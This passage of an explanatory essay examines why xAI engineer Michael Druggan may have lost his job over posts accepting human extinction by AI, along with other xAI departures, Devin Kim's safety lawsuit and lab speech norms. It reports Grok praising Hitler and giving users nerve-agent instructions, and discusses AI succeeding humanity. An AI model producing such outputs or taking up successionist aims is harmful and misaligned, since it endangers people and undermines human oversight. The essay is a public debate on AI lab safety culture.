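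By February 2026, Musk seemed to expect separate machines to take over most of the future. He told Patel that if current trends continue, humans will eventually have less than 1% of all intelligence, and that they will not control something vastly more intelligent than themselves. He said most of what colonises the galaxy will be robots. When Patel said that humans are not spreading chimpanzees through the world, Musk replied that people have at least set aside protected zones for them. He hoped Grok would treat humans better than that and help their civilisation expand. His example of the best future was Iain Banks's Culture novels, in which people live in comfort alongside far more intelligent machines. This is close to Druggan's ideal of humans coexisting peacefully with superintelligence.

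Musk also told Patel that it would be good for intelligence to continue into the future, "ideally" including human intelligence and consciousness. Patel asked whether SpaceX's purpose was for AI to carry on from Mars even if something happened to humans. Musk answered "Yeah", then said that he was "very pro-human" and wanted to make sure humans were "along for the ride". This is milder than the remark about extinction that he attributed to Page in court two months later, because Musk's ideal includes human survival. But he seems to see some good in a future without humans.

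Mowshowitz concludes that Musk is not exactly a successionist, since he would prefer humans to survive, but is "not all that torn up about it". Mowshowitz may be reading too much into a casual conversation, and he himself considers Musk an unreliable narrator. But if Musk meant what he said, the worked example's value of 0 for a future with AI and no humans is too low for him. At a value of 50, the highest risk he should accept would double to 60%. Above 70, he would have no more reason to stop than Druggan, but nothing he told Patel implies a value that high.

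## Why did Druggan's posts become a liability at xAI?

If Michael Druggan lost his place at xAI over his posts, the company was probably reacting to public embarrassment rather than trying to make its AI safer. Its reasons are unknown, so the best evidence is how it treated other employees, and most of those cases are also disputed.

### Four possible explanations

Musk may have objected to the view itself. He had quarrelled with Larry Page over it and might not have wanted to employ someone who sounded like Page. If so, xAI would probably object to anyone who accepts human extinction, whether they say so in public or in private, but not to people who fear it.

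Or the posts may have embarrassed a company whose founder presents himself as humanity's defender. Journalists contrasted that image with xAI's products. The Irish Times' *Going to hell in a handcart pushed by sentient AI* (2025) set Musk's description of himself as a "specist" beside xAI's flirtatious chatbot companions, which its columnist expected to pull people away from the real world. An engineer who called a parent selfish for wanting a child to live would have given critics a stronger example. A company worried about its image would act when such a post drew attention, but would ignore the same opinion expressed privately.

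Managers could also have feared that an engineer who didn't mind human extinction would be careless in safety work, or even side with an AI against its makers. If so, they would have valued colleagues who pressed for safeguards.

Finally, xAI may object to its staff posting on any subject without permission. SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, has punished unwelcome speech before. *SpaceX has reportedly fired the employees behind the letter* (Hetzner, 2022) describes an internal letter that asked SpaceX's management to distance itself publicly from Musk. SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, told staff that the company had investigated and "terminated a number of employees involved".

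### Other departures from xAI

Benjamin De Kraker's case is the closest to Druggan's. De Kraker worked on xAI's human data team, and in February 2025 he posted a personal ranking of AI models for writing code. He put Grok 3, which xAI had not yet released, behind three OpenAI models and marked its place as "expected, tbd". The only account of xAI's reasons for objecting is De Kraker's, which Windows Central's *Elon Musk says it's "weird"* (2025) quotes. He said xAI told him to delete the post or lose his job because he had acknowledged that Grok 3 existed. Musk and the company had already talked about Grok 3 in public. De Kraker suspected that the low ranking was the real reason, and he resigned rather than delete the post.

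His post had nothing to do with extinction, so it evidently didn't take much for xAI to object to an employee's post. Musk replied to the resignation with "That's weird", which suggests that someone below him had made the threat. Someone below him may also have dealt with Druggan, for reasons that had little to do with Musk's beliefs.

Robert Keele, xAI's general counsel, left in August 2025 after about a year. Gizmodo's *What’s Driving the Turnover at Musk’s AI Startup?* quotes Keele, who also praised Musk, as saying there was "daylight between our worldviews". *The exit of Elon Musk’s xAI CFO is the latest example* (Estrada, 2025) reports that he also cited his family. Nothing shows that the difference was about AI. Musk had spent part of that year working in the Trump White House, so Keele may well have meant politics. Neither article gives xAI's side.

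In the same month, co-founder Igor Babuschkin left xAI to work on AI that is "safe and beneficial to humanity". Musk replied, "We wouldn't be here without you", as SiliconANGLE's *Igor Babuschkin, co-founder of Elon Musk’s xAI, is leaving the company* (2025) reports. So Musk was willing to thank someone who cared about safety, at least when that person was a founder and criticised nobody as he left.

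Sulaiman Ghori, an engineer, left in January 2026, days after talking about xAI on a podcast called *Relentless*. He said that xAI had leased the land for its data centres on temporary terms because that was the fastest way to get permits. eWeek's *Elon Musk’s xAI Is Testing ‘Employees’ That Aren’t Human* reports that he also described AI agents that the company treated as staff. Shortly before he left, he had praised xAI and tried to recruit people for his team. Musk and xAI said nothing about his exit. IBTimes UK's *The 71-Minute Podcast that Cost an xAI Engineer his Job* cites only unnamed observers who believe the company let him go for being too candid.

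The timing is suggestive, but people left xAI often. Greg Yang, another co-founder, had Lyme disease and stepped down because of it a day after Ghori left. If Yang had given an interview that week, people would probably have blamed the interview. Michael Morris, a Columbia Business School professor whom Estrada quotes, puts executive turnover at Tesla at 27%, nearly double the industry average. If that is a yearly rate and xAI's staff left at the same rate, about 2.6% would leave in any given month. Among 40 employees who said something provocative in public, an average of one would leave within a month for unrelated reasons.

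There is also a possible counterexample from July 2025, the month Druggan probably left. Nikita Bier, who had just become head of product at X, which xAI owned, joked on X about an office where "AI researchers are building the Antichrist". Hours later, Grok began praising Hitler. Bier wrote that evening that he shouldn't have posted the joke. Rumours spread that the company had fired him, but Futurism could not confirm them in *AI Hitler Strikes Again*. He seems likely to have kept his job, which would mean that one embarrassing post did not always get someone fired.

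### Devin Kim's lawsuit

Devin Kim's lawsuit bears more directly on whether xAI wanted its engineers to worry about dangerous AI. Kim joined the company in 2024, helped train Grok and later led work on research tools. In June 2026 he sued xAI and SpaceX in a California state court, alleging that xAI fired him in September 2025 for raising safety concerns.

Bellan (2026), in *xAI fired an engineer who raised alarms about Grok safety*, gives the fullest account of the complaint. Kim says he warned repeatedly that Grok could foment discrimination and help spread information about weapons of mass destruction. He planned to present his findings in the week of September 15. The audience was to be xAI's leadership, according to Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026). Before he could present them, his supervisor, co-founder Jimmy Ba, told him they should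 go their separate ways and gave no satisfactory reason.

xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to Bellan, and there is no public report of a defence or a ruling. Kim announced his exit in October 2025 with a cheerful post about the systems he had helped build. That counts only slightly against him, since people looking for their next job seldom attack their last employer.

Kim's lawyers blame Ba and largely spare Musk. They say that Musk had told xAI to obey the law and test its models properly, and that Ba ignored him. Ba allegedly said he would rather release an unsafe model than one that performed poorly. He also allegedly told Kim, "AI will kill us all anyway". In August 2025, according to the complaint, Ba misrepresented a model called Grok Code 1 to avoid testing that EU rules required, and Musk had to intervene.

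Ba led research and safety at xAI until February 2026, when he left with a post thanking Musk, according to *X-odus* (Nolan, 2026). If Kim's account is true, the person in charge of safety was fatalistic about extinction and kept his job for at least five months after saying so. Being fatalistic about extinction doesn't mean approving of it, and Ba may have made the remark with regret or as a joke. But for a company afraid of careless staff, fatalism is just as worrying as Druggan's view, because someone who expects everyone to die anyway has little reason to take precautions. Ba allegedly made the remark in private, though, and Musk may never have heard it.

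If xAI dismissed both Druggan and Kim for what they said, neither a principled defense of humanity nor a fear of careless engineers would explain why it let Kim go. A ban on unapproved posts would explain Druggan's removal but not Kim's, since Kim says he complained inside the company. Both men made trouble for people who wanted to release Grok quickly, Druggan by drawing bad publicity and Kim by asking for more tests. Two managers may also have made separate decisions, with no consistent policy at xAI.

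### xAI's safety record

Critics inside and outside xAI described a company unlikely to screen its engineers for their views on human extinction. In July 2025 Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, called its handling of safety "completely irresponsible", in a criticism that Mowshowitz reproduces in *AI #125*. Barak considered Grok naming itself "MechaHitler" the smallest problem. He said that xAI had published no safety tests for its new model, that it was unclear whether the model had any safety training, and that Grok would advise users on chemical weapons, drugs and methods of suicide. He also said that xAI's companion chatbots amplified the worst problems of emotional dependence on AI.

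Barak acknowledged that he works for a competitor. But anyone could see that the test results were missing, and Mowshowitz also describes a user who simply asked Grok 4 how to make a nerve agent and got pages of instructions. xAI published its *Risk Management Framework* a month later.

The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* recounts harsher criticism that former employees shared with The Verge in February 2026. One said that many colleagues had become disillusioned with Grok's sexual content and lack of safety standards. Another said there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company", and that Musk had pushed for a less restricted model because he saw safety measures as censorship. The article also quotes advice to survive at xAI by "shutting up and doing what Elon wants".

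This is hard to reconcile with Kim's complaint, in which Musk is the one insisting on safeguards. Both accounts may be partly right, since Musk could want xAI to obey European law and avoid helping anyone build weapons while resisting limits on what Grok says about sex or politics.

Musk said that some of the departures were part of a reorganisation to "improve speed of execution". He answered the safety criticism with the line CryptoRank used as its headline, *Everyone's job is safety*. By that principle, safety was Druggan's job too, so xAI had some reason to care what he thought about extinction, though it had a better reason to keep Kim.

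### Was the view intolerable to Musk?

Musk later posted, on October 5, 2026, that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands control to its main software. Many readers found the post hard to tell apart from Druggan's position. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) collects some of the reactions. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, concluded that Musk was ready to replace humans with machines. Dean Ball of OpenAI understood him to mean that humanity was building a successor species.

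Musk's post doesn't go quite that far. A computer keeps its bootloader after it has started, and Musk wrote nothing about people dying. But the post gives humanity much the same role as the image of passing the torch.

But Musk wrote it about 15 months after Druggan probably left. In July 2024 Musk still called himself a speciesist in favour of humans, so he may have disliked Druggan's view more in 2025 than he would now. He may therefore have objected to the posts personally. Embarrassment may also have played a part, because a post that accepts human extinction looks worse at a company whose founder is famous for warning about it.

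### What people can say at other laboratories

Anthropic employees can evidently say in public that AI may kill everyone. Evan Hubinger backed Jacob Coxon in September 2026 and added that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Newport's *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* also quotes Samuel Marks, another Anthropic employee, who wrote that senior staff at AI developers are generally more worried than junior ones.

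Such candour also brings bad publicity. According to Axios, Hubinger's post came weeks before a share sale that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion, and many people saw the post as either a public relations blunder or fear marketing. Newport, a computer scientist, called this kind of talk "deranged" and suggested that Congress might step in.

Hubinger was not contradicting his employer, however. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already told Axios there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". An employee who wrote that human extinction would be fine would test Anthropic's tolerance more.

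OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in October 2026. The company accused them of a "breach of trust" over sensitive information and denied that their safety concerns played any part, the Associated Press reported. The three dispute this, and Korbak attributes the dismissal to contacts with METR, an outside group that evaluates AI models. The case bears on Druggan's mainly if they are right, because it would then show that people who fear disaster can also lose their jobs for how they raise it.

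People who accept extinction are more guarded. The New York symposium drew people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and most attendees stayed anonymous because they knew their view was taboo. Over drinks afterwards, a researcher from a major AI company told Vox it would be okay "on the cosmic level" if humans did not survive, because the AIs had been trained on human writing and so the human spirit would in some sense live on.

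Richard Sutton, by contrast, has discussed the end of humanity under his own name in a Wall Street Journal interview, which Slashdot excerpts in *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*. But Sutton has a Turing Award, and Larry Page, who argued for digital life in front of party guests, had co-founded Google. Perhaps what matters most is whether a person's career can withstand the reaction, and an ordinary engineer's usually can't.

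There is too little evidence to establish that laboratories tolerate fear of extinction and punish acceptance of it. Druggan's is the only known departure that might be a punishment for acceptance, and its cause is uncertain. Kim's allegation suggests the opposite pattern. Reporters do not cover posts that cause no trouble, so the known cases are a skewed sample. A proper test would require figures for how many employees had published each opinion and how many of them then lost their jobs, and nobody has those figures.

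### Should a laboratory dismiss someone for this view?

Safety work depends on people who badly want to avoid the worst outcome. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a future with AI and no humans is worth 100 less than a good one to Musk but only 20 less to Druggan. An engineer notices something odd in a test. Reporting it would cut the risk of extinction by two percentage points, but it would also take time and annoy colleagues, which the engineer counts as a loss of 1. An engineer with Musk's values would report it, because the lower risk is worth 0.02 × 100 = 2, while one with Druggan's values would not, because it is worth only 0.02 × 20 = 0.4.

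Real engineers have other motives, such as wanting to stay alive and do their jobs well. Druggan also hopes for peaceful coexistence, and there is no public evidence that he was careless at work. But an airline would ground even a pilot with an excellent record who said a crash might be worth it.

The pilot analogy, though, treats grounding a pilot as if it were the same as firing one, and it ignores what colleagues learn from a dismissal. Suppose five of a laboratory's hundred engineers accept human extinction and one of them says so online. If the laboratory dismisses that one, the other four learn to keep quiet, which makes them harder for managers to find.

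Building AI may also keep leading people to Druggan's view. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* argues that people who build AI they consider dangerous look for ways to ease the tension between their fears and their work. Many tell themselves that the risk is low, or that it is better if the good guys build AI. Some conclude that replacing humanity would be no tragedy. This is a conjecture about psychology.

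The public would also lose something from their silence. Coxon's resignation post drew more than 110 million views, and many people learned from the argument about it how seriously AI researchers take the risk of human extinction. The public has at least as much interest in knowing whether the people building AI would object to human extinction.

A laboratory is justified in dismissing someone whose conduct shows that they would ignore a danger. Dismissing someone for an opinion alone is much harder to justify, because the laboratory can instead keep people who accept human extinction away from decisions about whether a model is safe to release. It can also require a second person to approve each release, which offers some protection against successionists who never post their views.
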